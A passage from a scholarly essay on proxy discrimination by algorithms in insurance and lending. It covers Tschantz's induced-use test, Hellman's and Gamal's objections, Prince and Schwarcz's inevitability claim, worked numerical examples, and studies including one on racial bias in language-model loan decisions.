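Several of the parts are what Tschantz calls first-order relationships, which relate one variable to another. "Capacity" is the degree to which the feature, P, can recreate the protected attribute, T, and correlation is the simplest way to measure it. "Proxy use" holds when the value of P helps bring about the value of the decision, Ŷ. "Bottom line impact" is an association between T and Ŷ, such as a higher average price for the protected group.

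Induced use is a second-order relationship between two first-order ones, P's capacity to stand in for T and the use of P, in which the capacity causes the use. Tschantz takes this to mean that "the proxy is acting as a proxy". Capacity and use can also occur together by coincidence. Similarly, an investigator who knows that a house had faulty wiring and burned down still doesn't know whether the wiring started the fire.

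Tschantz describes a different second-order relationship, between the use of a proxy and harm. A model may use a proxy while the protected group pays more because of some other part of the model. He calls the use of the proxy "consequential" only if it produces the difference between the groups. A use can be consequential without being induced, as in the example of the 200 policyholders.

### Two portfolios with the same price list

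As before, 80 of the 100 members of the protected group and 20 of the 100 non-members live in the district. In case A, expected claims depend only on group membership, at £200 a year for members and £100 for non-members. In case B, they depend only on address, at £180 a year in the district and £120 elsewhere.

As with the earlier pair of portfolios, an insurer that knows only addresses can't see this difference, so it will charge £180 in the district and £120 elsewhere in both cases. The protected group will pay £168 on average and the others £132, a gap of £36.

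The first-order relationships are therefore the same in the two cases. The address predicts the group equally well, changing a person's address changes the price by £60, and the protected group pays £36 more. The use of the address is also consequential in both. If an auditor gave the same model the average address for everyone, and it returned the average price, all 200 people would pay £150 and the gap would disappear.

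The cases differ in how claims vary once one of the two variables is held fixed:

| Difference in average claims | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| District compared with elsewhere | £60 | £60 |
| The same, among people in the same group | £0 | £60 |
| Protected group compared with others | £100 | £36 |
| The same, among people at the same kind of address | £100 | £0 |

Tschantz reads Prince and Schwarcz's account of unintentional proxies in these terms. On his reading, T fully carries the association between P and Y, so holding T fixed removes it. Holding P fixed, by contrast, does not remove the association between T and Y. For average claims, the two conditions are

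E[Y | P=1, T=t] = E[Y | P=0, T=t] for each group t, and

E[Y | T=1, P=p] ≠ E[Y | T=0, P=p] for each kind of address p.

E[Y | P=1, T=t] means the average outcome among people who have the feature and belong to group t. Case A meets both conditions. Case B is the reverse, because the address accounts for the whole £36 difference in claims between the groups.

The four tests give these verdicts:

| Test | Measurement | Case A | Case B |
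|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Address identifies the group for 80% of people | Proxy | Proxy |
| Two-sided correlation | Score of 0.16 | Proxy only if the threshold is 0.16 or lower | Proxy only if the threshold is 0.16 or lower |
| Correlation plus influence | Correlation of 0.6; a random change of address alters the price half the time | Proxy use | Proxy use |
| Induced use | Part of the £60 difference that disappears within groups | £60: induced use | £0: not induced use |

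No refinement of the other three tests could separate the cases, because those tests use only the addresses, groups and prices, which are identical across the cases. To apply the induced-use test, an auditor also needs to know how much people in each group cost at each kind of address. This is hard to find out, even for a firm that records the protected attribute. A lender, for example, learns who repays only from the people it lends to.

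### Fully or in part

Tschantz uses the word "mediate" for T's role, which suggests a causal chain from address to group to claims. Such a chain would make no sense for race, since moving house does not change a person's race. But the same numbers would appear if group membership affected both where people live and what they claim. The within-group comparison works in either case, so an auditor can make it without the full causal graph that Kilbertus and colleagues require.

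Full mediation is stricter than Prince and Schwarcz's wording, "at least in part". By that standard, the address was also a proxy in the earlier portfolio, where both the group and the district raised claims. A regulator could avoid choosing between the two standards by reporting the share of the difference that disappears within groups, which would be 100% in case A, 50% in the mixed portfolio and 0% in case B.

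The calculation fails when the feature and the protected attribute match perfectly. At Tschantz's gym, all the women use the same locker room, so nobody can tell from records of members' exits whether a member's exit depends on the room or on sex. Someone who knows the building can answer at once. Tschantz says that when two features predict an outcome equally well, deciding which is a proxy for the other takes domain knowledge.

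This is a serious gap, because perfect proxies may be the worst kind. *Learning to Discriminate* considers a tool for predicting reoffending that learns a perfect proxy for race from data that omits race. Omitting race would then not weaken the link between race and the tool's errors. The paper argues that, on some explanations of why discrimination is wrong, using such a tool would probably be more wrong than using a traditional one with an imperfect proxy.

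### Retraining without the correlation

Tschantz also outlines an experiment in which an auditor runs the learning algorithm on some data sets where P can stand in for T and on others where it cannot. If the resulting models use P only when it can stand in for T, that capacity causes the use. In the test for a consequential use, by contrast, the auditor alters the inputs to a finished model without retraining it.

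The difficulty is how to remove the capacity. Tschantz sees no obvious standard way to do it, and the two cases show how much depends on the method. Suppose the auditor wants to break the correlation between address and group in the records of the 200 policyholders, then retrain the model on address alone. Three simple methods would give these differences in price between the district and elsewhere, ignoring chance variation:

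| Method | Case A | Case B | Apparent verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the addresses among all policyholders | £0 | £0 | Induced use in both |
| Shuffle the group labels among all policyholders | £60 | £60 | Induced use in neither |
| Reweight the records so that half of each group lives in the district | £0 | £60 | Induced use in case A only |

Shuffling the addresses breaks their link with claims as well as with the group, so the algorithm would stop using them in either case. Shuffling the group labels has no effect, because they are not among the algorithm's inputs. Reweighting counts each of the 80 group members in the district as 0.625 of a person and each of the 20 elsewhere as 2.5, and swaps these weights for people outside the group. It gives the expected answer because it preserves the average claims for each combination of group and address.

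Reweighting is therefore the natural choice here, but it does not reproduce what would happen in a less segregated town. Suppose the district in case B has high claims because the council neglects the roads in areas where the protected group lives. If the groups lived side by side, the council might repair the roads, and the £60 difference would shrink. If "breaking the correlation" means this kind of change, the correlation helps cause the insurer's use of the address even in case B. An auditor has to decide which of these questions to answer before choosing a method. Tschantz leaves a mathematical definition of this kind of causation to future work.

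The experiment also works badly for intentional proxies. If a bank employee wrote a rule by hand to refuse everyone in a Black neighbourhood, there would be no algorithm to retrain, and the rule would stay the same whatever the data. Tschantz notes that the experiment would also miss a decision-maker who picked an algorithm to exploit the correlation. An investigator would learn more from evidence of that person's intent, such as emails.

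### Using a feature because the protected attribute is unavailable

A firm may also use a feature because the law bars it from using the protected attribute. Tschantz calls this "substituting", and it often accompanies induced use. In case A, an insurer that could price by group would charge the two groups £200 and £100 and would not need the address. Under a ban, it would use the address both because it cannot use the group and because the address is correlated with the group. Researchers look for this kind of switch by adding the protected attribute to a regression model.

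Tschantz gives an example of substitution without induced use. P and T both help predict Y but are not correlated with each other. The firm needs only a certain level of accuracy, which it can reach with either one. P costs more to obtain, so the firm will use T if it can and P if it cannot.

Suppose that expected claims are £100 a year, plus £50 for members of the protected group and £50 for people who park on the street. Street parking is equally common in both groups. Group membership and street parking each explain half of the variation in expected claims, and the insurer is satisfied with explaining half. Group membership is already on the application form, but the insurer would have to send somebody to check where people park. If pricing by group were banned, the insurer would pay for these checks and use parking in its model instead. Since parking doesn't predict group membership,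 the average price would be the same for both groups. A legislature would probably be pleased with this result.

His example of induced use without substitution involves an algorithm that tries to use every available feature correlated with the outcome. Ridge regression is such an algorithm, because it penalises large weights and so tends to spread the weight over correlated features. If P is correlated with T and T with Y, the algorithm will use P because of these correlations, even when T is also available.

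Case A can illustrate this too. Given both group and address, an ordinary regression would add £100 for membership of the group and nothing for the address. A ridge regression with a penalty of ten times the sum of the squared weights would add about £78 for membership and £11 for the address. If the insurer withheld the group, the weight on the address would rise from £11 to £50. Tschantz is right that the model uses the address either way. But most of that £50 appears only when the group is missing, so if use comes in degrees, the address partly substitutes for the group.

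The ridge example also shows that a firm can use a protected attribute and a proxy for it at the same time. Tschantz therefore does not require T to be unused, although many discussions of proxies assume that it is.

### Tschantz's doubts about a single definition

Tschantz concludes that no set of these relationships is clearly necessary and sufficient for proxy discrimination. He finds no firm cut-offs, but thinks the term fits better as more of the relationships hold, as they hold more strongly, and as the attributes involved become more important and sensitive.

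The moral arguments also differ on which relationship matters. If proxy discrimination is wrong because it reproduces the result of open discrimination, an auditor should look at the gap between groups and whether the proxy caused it. Cases A and B are alike in both respects. If it is wrong because a firm does indirectly what it may not do directly, the auditor should look for induced use.

A third answer follows from a 1997 article by Alexander and Cole, which Tschantz discusses. They thought the law forbids rational discrimination partly to catch the irrational kind and partly because open use of race reinforces negative attitudes. Neither reason applies to a rational proxy that nobody has noticed, so they hesitated to condemn it. They imagined a school that does not know its successful admissions rule works through race. The school's ignorance clears it of bias, but keeping the rule after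 learning why it works looks much the same as having chosen it knowingly. They admitted that rewarding ignorance in this way was uncomfortable. Tschantz infers that, on their view, auditors should concentrate on intentional proxies.

He concludes that anyone who wants to define proxy discrimination precisely and eliminate it must either adopt an "artificially narrow" definition, which would deserve another name, or "disallow almost all classification". He thinks the concept arose largely as a lament that machine learning makes disparities between groups so hard to avoid, and he does not regard this dilemma as a defect in it. The concept remains useful for raising a cluster of concerns, but not on its own for deciding which features or models to prohibit.

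The claim that almost all classification would be disallowed is convincing for correlation and influence with low thresholds, since nearly every useful feature has some link with race or sex. Induced use is narrower, and a defender can argue that it is not an artificial category because it covers the uses that undo a ban on pricing by group, which happens in case A but not in case B. The defender could also give it a different name without weakening the argument.

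But without a minimum, "at least in part" brings the problem back, because almost any feature slightly linked to a predictive attribute can owe some of its usefulness to that link. Sharma suggests setting thresholds for his correlation-based test by using features that reviewers have already accepted, such as credit scores, as reference points. A regulator could do the same for induced use, though people who object to credit scores would not accept that reference point.

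A feature need not be banned because it is called a proxy. Sharma's example is the length of a borrower's credit history, which helps predict repayment but can reveal age. A lender could cap the recorded length so that the feature no longer identifies older borrowers but still distinguishes people with short histories.

Sharma objects to induced use for a different reason. He cites a similar definition from the US Federal Reserve, under which a proxy predicts the outcome only through its association with a demographic group. He considers this insufficient in practice because the same feature may be a proxy in one model and not in another, depending on the outcome being predicted. That dependence is inconvenient for a lender with hundreds of features and several models, but it also makes the definition plausible. The sickle-cell test is not a proxy for race when a clinic uses it to predict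 sickle cell anaemia, but it would be if an employer used the result to avoid hiring Black applicants.

In *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) propose separate tests for proxy capacity and proxy use in European law, and hold that direct discrimination requires both. Their proposal suggests that lawyers can build a test from some of Tschantz's elements without first defining proxy discrimination in general.

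### Hellman's hard proxy problem

Hellman thinks the search for a general definition goes wrong earlier. She borrows the term "hard proxy problem" from Johnson's *The Hard Proxy Problem* (2024). The hard problem is to say what makes a feature a proxy, as opposed to the practical problem of how to stop an algorithm from finding a new proxy each time somebody removes one.

Hellman tests the statistical, historical and intentional accounts on two cases. In one, a life insurer's algorithm uses membership in a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease. In the other, a bank's algorithm uses zip codes to predict repayment, and Black and Latino applicants lose access to loans even though nobody intended this.

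| Account | Facebook group as a proxy for genetic risk | Zip code as a proxy for race |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical (Prince and Schwarcz) | Yes | No, on Hellman's reading |
| Historical (Johnson) | Probably not | Yes |
| Intentional (US constitutional law) | No | No |

The historical account probably doesn't cover the Facebook group, because people with a genetic disease would seek each other's company even in a society that had never mistreated them. The intentional account covers neither case. Hellman takes this account from *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a US Supreme Court case about a preference for veterans in Massachusetts state jobs when 97.7% of veterans were men. The Court required proof that the legislature had acted because of the harm to women and not merely in spite of it.

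The zip code doesn't count as a proxy under the statistical account because Hellman reads Prince and Schwarcz as requiring that its predictive power come "only" from the correlation. She says that the predictive power of zip codes is not entirely, or even mainly, due to race. If some of it is due to race, the zip code would count as a proxy under a test requiring only that its predictive power come "at least in part" from the correlation.

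Hellman does not think such examples can identify the correct account, because people use the word "proxy" in all three ways and there is nothing further to discover about what a proxy really is. She suspects that readers judging an example are asking whether the law or morality should treat the feature as if it were the protected attribute. She calls a feature that deserves this treatment a "normative proxy". Using one can be permissible, but it needs the same strong justification as using the attribute itself.

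The answer then depends on the purpose of the rule. Hellman makes a comparison with voting. Sarah cannot attend a meeting of her club, so she signs a form that lets Paul vote on her behalf. Paul is her proxy whether or not their opinions are correlated. If the club's president could appoint anyone to cast Sarah's vote without her say, the rules might call that person her proxy, but the arrangement would defeat the purpose of voting, which is to let her make her own choice.

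In discrimination, two questions take the place of that point about choice. One is what it means to discriminate because of race. Hellman uses the example of Jack, who rejects race as a consideration but unconsciously rates a Black applicant, Jamal, as less qualified than a white applicant, Jane. Jack has discriminated because of race if that means race caused the worse treatment, but not if it means he took race as his reason. On the "reasons" view, an algorithm almost never uses proxies, since it has no reasons of its own and somebody would have to tell it to look for proxies. The "causes" view leaves all three accounts possible.

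Hellman thinks the law protects certain attributes because treating people differently by race or sex is especially likely to demean them. Together with the causes view, this implies that having attended Wellesley, the women's college, is a normative proxy for sex, because marking down job applicants who went there expresses much the same thing as marking down women. Zip code is a less clear case, but it is plausibly a proxy for race because people associate it with the history of redlining.

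In her third case, a university prefers applicants whose parents did not go to college because it wants to admit more Black and Latino students. The correlation with race is the reason for the preference, so this is induced use in Tschantz's sense. But Hellman denies that it is a normative proxy, because the preference does not demean anyone in the way an open racial preference might. A July 2025 memorandum from the US Attorney General, which she cites, takes the opposite position on neutral criteria that institutions adopt to favour a protected group.

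Hellman's test works best for features with a public meaning. It is harder to apply to an obscure combination of purchases and browsing habits that identifies people with a genetic risk. Using that combination may express nothing, although it could raise their premiums as much as a genetic test would. Her framework can handle such cases if the answer to her second question varies from law to law. If a ban is meant to share the cost of illness, an insurer that recovers that cost through obscure features defeats the ban's purpose as much as one that uses a genetic test. Induced use would then be a good account of a normative proxy for that ban, though perhaps not for a rule against demeaning people.

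### Does "holding race fixed" make sense?

These calculations all assume that an analyst can separate the protected attribute from the feature. In *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* (*California Law Review*, April 2026), the legal scholar Fanna Gamal rejects this assumption for race, because she thinks features like those in the Thind case have been part of race itself.

She finds that the courts have no consistent account of racial proxies. In *Rice v. Cayetano*, the US Supreme Court held that ancestry was a proxy for race in an election open only to descendants of people who lived in Hawaii in 1778. It did so although a mostly white voter could qualify and a Polynesian voter whose ancestors arrived later could not. A federal appeals court took a narrower view when an employer withdrew a job offer from a Black woman because she would not cut off her locs. That court accepted that the hairstyle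 was associated with race but held that it was not a proxy, because a person can change it. In a case about bail in Chicago, another appeals court accepted neighbourhood and arrest history as plausible proxies for race but found no explanation of how pending criminal charges were linked to race, despite well-documented racial disparities in charging.

Gamal's explanation is that judges rely on a "racial common sense" that they do not defend, and that programmers now do the same. A calculation that holds race fixed still depends on this kind of intuition, because it needs data on race. People choose a category for themselves, or an institution chooses for them, according to shared ideas about who belongs where. Those ideas have long relied on ancestry, hair and residence. In the late nineteenth century, for instance, US census-takers were to classify people of mixed white and Native American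 descent as white if they lived among white people, and as Indian if they lived among Indians. A person's address may therefore have helped determine the racial category whose influence the analyst wants to remove from the address.

In measurement, this is a matter of degree. Suppose that in case A the official who records people's groups is influenced by where they live. He records ten of the 20 members who live outside the district as "others", and ten of the 20 others who live inside it as members. Recorded members would cost £189 on average inside the district and £200 elsewhere, while recorded others would cost £100 and £111. Within each recorded group, the district difference would be −£11 instead of zero, compared with £60 when the auditor ignores groups. The circular recording distorts the test but does not make it meaningless. If the official recorded groups by address alone, group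 and address would match perfectly, and the comparison would fail as it does at the gym.

A deeper objection draws on the view of the philosopher Lily Hu, whom Hellman discusses. Hu holds that some correlations with "Black" reveal what being Black in a society consists in, as well as tracking what happens to Black people. On such a view, living in a neglected and segregated district may be part of being Black in that society, so the £60 difference in case B may itself be racial even though it is just as large within each recorded group. If so, the induced-use test would clear the insurer by counting part of race as "mere address".

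The 20 people in the district who do not belong to the group also pay the extra £60, which supports a defender's claim that it is a cost of the place. This is not decisive, because the neglect could be aimed at the group and also affect its neighbours. Further analysis of the claims records would not settle the question, because the disagreement is about what to count as race.

Hellman replies that the choice often makes no practical difference. If an employer refuses to hire wheelchair users, we can call wheelchair use a proxy for disability or a part of disability, and the employer has to meet the same high standard of justification either way. This reply helps with clear cases, but not when an auditor would have used the within-group comparison to find out whether an address is a proxy. Hellman also concedes that some features might count as part of race without counting as normative proxies.

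A more modest defence is to limit what the test is taken to show. When a law forbids insurers to price by a recorded category, an auditor can calculate how far pricing by address restores the price difference that the law removed. The result applies only to that category and that law. It leaves open whether the category captures race adequately and whether it is fair for people in the district to pay more. Limiting the test in this way leaves out very little when the category is a BRCA variant, but a good deal when it is race.

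Some scholars would avoid the difficulty by ignoring the inputs and comparing outcomes for different groups. Gamal answers that this comparison also requires racial categories, and that the scholars must still decide how large a difference to tolerate. Anyone who attributes the tolerated difference to race itself risks treating a social arrangement as a fact of nature. An auditor who reports a within-group comparison could at least state which categories were used, who assigned people to them, and whether address played any part in the assignment.

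## When a learning algorithm finds proxies by itself

A bank that redlined had to choose its proxy, but Prince and Schwarcz argue that a learning algorithm can end up with one that nobody chose. They write that proxy discrimination is "virtually inevitable" when the law withholds a directly predictive attribute, such as a genetic test result, from an algorithm.

Prince and Schwarcz argue that a learning algorithm keeps whatever combinations of data reduce its errors, without a theory of why they work. If it lacks genetic test results, it may get some of the same information from what people watch, what they buy and where they go. The more data it has, the better these substitutes should become.

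Prince and Schwarcz also don't expect much from extending a ban to the obvious proxies. GINA already does this by defining genetic information to include family medical history, taking part in genetic research and seeing a genetic counsellor. New York and California have extended their definitions of race to cover hairstyles such as braids and twists. Such bans may stop a manager deliberately looking for a substitute. But an algorithm without records of visits to counsellors could use membership of a social media page about genetics. If race were directly predictive, an algorithm without data on race or hairstyles could use purchases of hair products. People with a BRCA variant might be recognisable only from a combination of their movements, browsing and shopping, which nobody would think to put on a list of banned proxies.

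### The guess inside a good prediction

Prince and Schwarcz make the argument in words, but a standard identity from probability theory shows what it depends on. Let X stand for all the neutral inputs together. The average outcome among people with the same inputs is

E[Y | X] = Pr[T=1 | X] × E[Y | X, T=1] + Pr[T=0 | X] × E[Y | X, T=0].

An algorithm that minimises squared errors approximates E[Y | X], in which T does not appear. But this expectation is a weighted average of the expected outcomes for members and non-members of the protected group, weighted by the probability of belonging to each group given X. In the portfolio where members cost £600 a year and everyone else costs £400, 80% of the people in the district are members, so the best prediction for somebody there is 0.8 × £600 + 0.2 × £400 = £560. The algorithm gets this figure by averaging past claims in the district, without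 needing to calculate the 80% or infer anyone's group.

The identity also shows what "inevitable" requires:

- The protected attribute must add predictive power. If members and non-members with the same inputs cost the same, the weights make no difference.
- The data must encode the attribute. If everyone has the same probability of membership whatever their inputs, no input can stand in for it.
- The algorithm must be able to express the combination of inputs that carries the information, and to find it in the records it has.

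Prince and Schwarcz build predictive power into their phrase "directly predictive", and assume that big data and better software will supply whatever else an algorithm needs to find proxies. This is plausible, but more data can also work against their conclusion. The new data may include the neutral causes that the protected attribute stood in for, and the attribute would then add less to the prediction. Prince and Schwarcz themselves quote Barocas and Selbst's remark that membership of a protected class may be irrelevant "given a large number of input features".

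### Three pathways from the attribute to the outcome

Whether more data helps depends on why the protected attribute predicts the outcome. Prince and Schwarcz distinguish three pathways. In each one a neutral feature stands in for the attribute:

| Pathway | Neutral feature | Protected attribute | Why the attribute predicts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Visits to a support group's website | Huntington's gene | It causes the outcome | Illness |
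| Opaque | Shopping at a men's clothing store | Sex | It indicates driving care, which is hard to measure | Car insurance claims |
| Indirect | Netflix viewing | Sex | It indicates height, which the employer could record | Job performance |

Huntington's disease is the clearest causal case. People with more than a certain number of repeats in the HTT gene are almost certain to develop it, people below the threshold never do, and no other variable improves the forecast. An insurer that could not use the genetic test could still learn a lot from family history, since the child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the gene. If it could not use family history either, it might use visits to a support group's website.

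Suppose that 100 of an insurer's million policyholders carry the gene, and that each carrier adds £10,000 to expected yearly claims. Fifty of them have visited the website, and so have 1,000 policyholders without the gene, many of them relatives or carers. Visitors would cost about £476 more than non-visitors on average. If the insurer charged visitors that much more, 1,000 of the 1,050 people paying the surcharge would not have the gene. More data could only make the substitutes more accurate, not remove the problem, because there is no neutral cause behind the gene for the insurer to measure.

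The opaque pathway covers two situations. In the first, nobody knows the cause. Researchers may know that a genetic variant is correlated with a disease without knowing whether the variant causes the disease or only tends to occur alongside another stretch of DNA that does. In the second, people understand the cause but cannot easily measure it. Sex predicts car insurance claims partly because young women tend to drive more safely than young men, but few insurers have had good data on how carefully each customer drives.

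Telematics devices, which record things like sudden stops, are changing this. Prince and Schwarcz expect that algorithms may stop using proxies for sex as such data spreads. The extent of the change will depend on how accurate the devices are. Suppose that careless drivers cost £800 a year and careful ones £400, and that 60% of men and 40% of women are careless. Men then cost £80 more on average. With a perfect device, knowing a driver's sex would not improve the prediction. But if the device classified only 80% of careless drivers and 80% of careful drivers correctly, men would still cost £52 more on average than women with the same reading. A man with a good reading is more likely than a woman with one to be a careless driver the device has missed. A feature that revealed sex would therefore still improve predictions, though by less than it would without the device.

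The insurer also has to use the new data. If telematics data became available and an insurer ignored it, Prince and Schwarcz would reclassify its proxy discrimination from opaque to indirect, but its customers would pay the same prices as before.

In the indirect pathway, an employer needs tall staff but has no record of applicants' heights. Sex would help to predict height, but the law forbids using it, so the algorithm uses Netflix viewing, which helps to predict sex. An employer who refuses to interview people with traditionally female names because he wants tall workers does much the same thing. Recording height or finding a better neutral predictor of it would solve the problem. Prince and Schwarcz suggest recent clothing purchases as such a predictor. These aren't fully neutral, since clothes also reveal sex, but trouser lengths could at least distinguish tall women from short ones.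 Because the missing information is obtainable, Prince and Schwarcz call indirect proxy discrimination possible but "hardly inevitable".

### Sex and life expectancy

Real attributes seldom predict an outcome through a single pathway. Women live longer than men on average, and Prince and Schwarcz suggest reasons of all three kinds. Hormones may have a direct effect. The role of caregiver may lengthen women's lives in ways that nobody can readily measure. Men and women also differ in how much they smoke, drink and overeat, what hazards they face at work and how often they see a doctor, all of which an insurer could record. If an insurer may not use sex, and its algorithm predicts mortality from first names or social media "likes" instead, the names and likes will partly capture the effects of all three.

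Prince and Schwarcz do not estimate the size of these effects, so the following figures are invented. Suppose men cost a life insurer $100 a year more than women, of which $30 comes from hormones, $20 from caregiving and $50 from smoking and the other measurable differences. Recording all the measurable differences would leave $50 of the gap unexplained, and names would lose half their value as a proxy for sex. The $20 would remain until somebody found a way to measure the effect of caregiving. The $30 would remain until the insurer measured hormones, and regulators might well regard that measurement as another proxy for sex.

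Proxies can also form chains, which complicates things further. Shopping patterns might indicate gender, which indicates sex, which indicates height. Prince and Schwarcz conclude that it is "immensely difficult, if not impossible" to say in advance how likely a particular algorithm is to discriminate by proxy. This is hard to reconcile with calling proxy discrimination inevitable, unless "inevitable" applies only to the part of an attribute's predictive power that no neutral data can explain. A legislature would rarely know how large that part is.

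### When the algorithm misses the combination

An algorithm might fail to use information that its data contain, as with the xor table from earlier, in which two coin-toss features reveal the protected attribute together but not separately. Suppose members of the protected group cost £600 each and everyone else £400, and the insurer records only those two features. A model that adds up separate effects would predict £500 for everyone, because neither feature predicts claims alone. A decision tree that split people by both features could predict every person's cost exactly. But many tree-building programs choose one split at a time, and since splitting by either feature first doesn't reduce the error, the program might stop before it used both.

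A proxy for a rare attribute is hard to learn because the data contain few cases. The insurer in the Huntington's example had a million policyholders, including 50 carriers who had visited the website. An insurer with 10,000 policyholders would expect to have only one carrier in total, and no algorithm could learn a reliable pattern from one person. Although the gene is Prince and Schwarcz's best example of predictive power, a small insurer's algorithm is unlikely to find a proxy for it unaided.

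An insurer might get around this by using a model that someone else trained on much more data. Such a model can turn raw information about a customer into an embedding, a list of numbers that other models use as inputs. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) warns that an auditor who fails to recover a protected attribute from an embedding has not shown that it is absent, since a different model might detect it. The attribute may also become predictable only when the insurer combines the embedding with its other data. The paper therefore suggests comparing how well the attribute can be predicted from the other data, from the embedding, and from both together.

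### Whether deleting proxies only moves the problem

Writers on algorithms often take it for granted that models will reconstruct an attribute withheld from them. Tschantz says that hiding an attribute does not prevent machine learning from effectively recreating it. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) says in its review of earlier work that models often select variables strongly correlated with protected attributes, "effectively reconstructing the forbidden attribute". The claim that this happens "often" is weaker than the claim that it happens "inevitably", and easier to defend.

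Gillis and Spiess's comparison of lending models fitted to different samples bears more closely on whether one proxy can replace another than their deletion test does. In that test, part of the racial gap survived the removal of race and its ten closest correlates, which seems at first to support the stronger claim. For the comparison, they drew ten samples from the same simulated population and fitted a lasso, a regression that drops features which contribute little, to each. The lasso could choose from more than eighty variables, and its choices varied considerably from sample to sample, but the predictions they compared were distributed across the racial groups in much the same way. A regulator who banned the features in one of these models might therefore find that the next model used other features to produce a similar distribution, just as Datta and colleagues found a new proxy for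 marital status after deleting relationship status.

But race had no direct effect on default in the simulation, so inferring it would not have improved the predictions of an algorithm that had all the other variables. If some of the ten variables correlated with race affected default, deleting them could have made race useful for prediction, because it would carry information about the deleted variables, as in the indirect pathway. Deleting variables to remove proxies for race can therefore lead an algorithm to find new ones.

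The gap did shrink, however, so deletion reduced the problem as well as moving it. The same can happen in the Huntington's example. Suppose a regulator bans the use of website visits, and the next best feature picks out 20 carriers and 2,000 other people. The surcharge would fall from £476 to about £98, though nearly twice as many people would pay it. Prince and Schwarcz concede that the replacement may be "slightly less accurate", but how much less will vary between data sets.

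Withholding the attribute can also hurt the protected group. Gillis and Spiess give the example of credit scores that treat loans from mainstream banks more favourably than loans from finance companies. If minority borrowers rely more on finance companies, their scores may understate how reliably they repay. A lender that knew a borrower's race could give the score less weight for minority borrowers. An algorithm that inferred race from other data might make some of the same correction, which would lower the price of their loans. Prince and Schwarcz would not call that proxy discrimination, because their definition requires disproportionate harm.

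### Flexibility and triangulation in mortgage lending

Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) get closer to measuring how much inference matters. In *Predictably Unequal?*, they predicted default on real US mortgages with both traditional and machine-learning models. They note that a better model can affect racial groups differently for two reasons. It may be more flexible, and so describe the relationship between borrowers' characteristics and default more accurately. Or it may "triangulate", which means inferring an excluded characteristic, such as race, from the others.

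Flexibility can widen a gap without any inference about race. Suppose that default risk is 2% for borrowers with low debt, 4% for those with medium debt and 12% for those with high debt, whatever their race. There are 100 borrowers at each level. A model that can only fit a straight line would predict 1%, 6% and 11%, while a flexible one would predict the true figures. The two racial groups have 150 borrowers each:

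| | Protected group | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Low, medium and high debt | 50, 30 and 70 people | 50, 70 and 30 people |
| Average prediction, straight line | 6.7% | 5.3% |
| Average prediction, flexible model | 7.1% | 4.9% |
| Borrowers whose predicted risk falls | 20% | 47% |

The gap between the groups grows from 1.3 to 2.1 percentage points, and more than twice as many people in the other group benefit from the new model. But borrowers with the same debt get the same prediction, and it is correct for both groups. The model has a disparate impact without induced use, because debt would predict default just as well if the model held race fixed.

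A researcher can separate the effect of flexibility from that of triangulation by including race as an input to both the simple model and the flexible one. Inferring race then cannot improve either model's predictions, so any remaining advantage of the flexible model must come from its flexibility.

About 65% of white non-Hispanic and Asian borrowers gained from the machine-learning model, compared with about 50% of Black and Hispanic borrowers. Fuster and colleagues attribute the difference mostly to the model's flexibility, which counts against the idea that machine learning harms minority borrowers mainly by inferring their race, at least in mortgage lending. A lender that adopted the better model would still leave a larger share of minority borrowers worse off.

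Gillis and Spiess cite the same research as evidence that excluding race has little effect on default predictions for real mortgages. This could be because race adds little once a model has the other data, or because the other data reveal race so well that the model loses nothing when a lender removes it. The larger role of flexibility makes the first explanation more likely, but comparing predictions with and without race could not have distinguished the two.

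### Language models and the names of colleges

Large language models can pick up an association between race and creditworthiness without seeing a lender's records. Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, tested five openly available models from 2024, which are well behind today's. In the simplest experiment, they told each model that a Black or white man wanted a loan, and asked whether to approve it and at what interest rate. They varied his credit score from 500 to 850 and kept everything else the same. Mistral 7B, one of the smaller models, offered higher rates to Black applicants, mainly when the score was below 600, and the difference shrank above 650.

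They then withheld race and mentioned the applicant's college. The college activated the same internal layers of the model, the successive stages of its calculation, as an explicit mention of race had. This suggests that the model was treating the college as information about race, although a layer can represent many things at once. They also adjusted the models' internal activity to counteract the representation of race, which reduced racial disparities by 33% on average and by up to 70%. This is better evidence that the representation affected the decisions.

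The result is worrying for lenders, but it fits Prince and Schwarcz's argument poorly. Their algorithm finds a proxy because the protected attribute helps predict claims or defaults in the firm's own records. Cook and Kazinnik's models had learned from general text and had not been trained to predict which of a bank's borrowers would default. Cook and Kazinnik could not cleanly separate statistical inference about risk from prejudice absorbed from the text, but they think prejudice played a substantial role. A language model may therefore use a proxy for race even when race adds nothing to an accurate forecast.

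Later audits use more realistic applications. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) takes real US mortgage applications, leaves out race, and varies only whether the model is told that the property is in a mostly white or a mostly minority area. It also examines the models' reasons for refusing loans, since a model with equal refusal rates could still give one group reasons that make reapplying harder. Because the area's racial make-up is a strong hint, the design can test whether a model acts on a racial cue, but not whether it would have found an obscure one by itself.

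### How often all three conditions hold

Evidence from insurance is scarcer. Huang and Hooker examined quoted premiums from 34 car insurers in Illinois and found a statistically significant sign of proxy discrimination at every one. At 16 of them, it was also larger than their threshold. They relied on zip code averages and on inferred race, and they present the results as an illustration of their method. Because they tested prices, not claims, they could not show whether race helped predict what customers cost insurers.

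| Evidence | Does race add predictive power? | Do the inputs encode race? | Does the model use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gillis and Spiess: simulated loans | No, by assumption | Yes | Not shown |
| Fuster and colleagues: US mortgages | Probably a little | Probably | At most a minor part of the effect |
| Cook and Kazinnik: language models | Not tested | Yes, through the college | Probably |
| Huang and Hooker: car insurance prices | Not tested | Yes, through the zip code | Signs of it at all 34 insurers |

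Only the mortgage study bears on all three conditions together, and in that study inference seems to matter less than flexibility. Prince and Schwarcz's claim depends most on predictive power, which the other three studies leave out or assume away.

All four concern race, to which Prince and Schwarcz's argument applies least clearly, because neutral variables such as income may explain much of what race predicts. The argument is strongest for genes and existing illnesses, because no unmeasured neutral cause explains what they predict. An insurer with records from before a ban could test the argument directly by training one model with the medical information and another without it, then measuring how much of the first model's price difference between healthy and sick customers the second reproduced.

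## Testing an insurance model by adding the protected attribute

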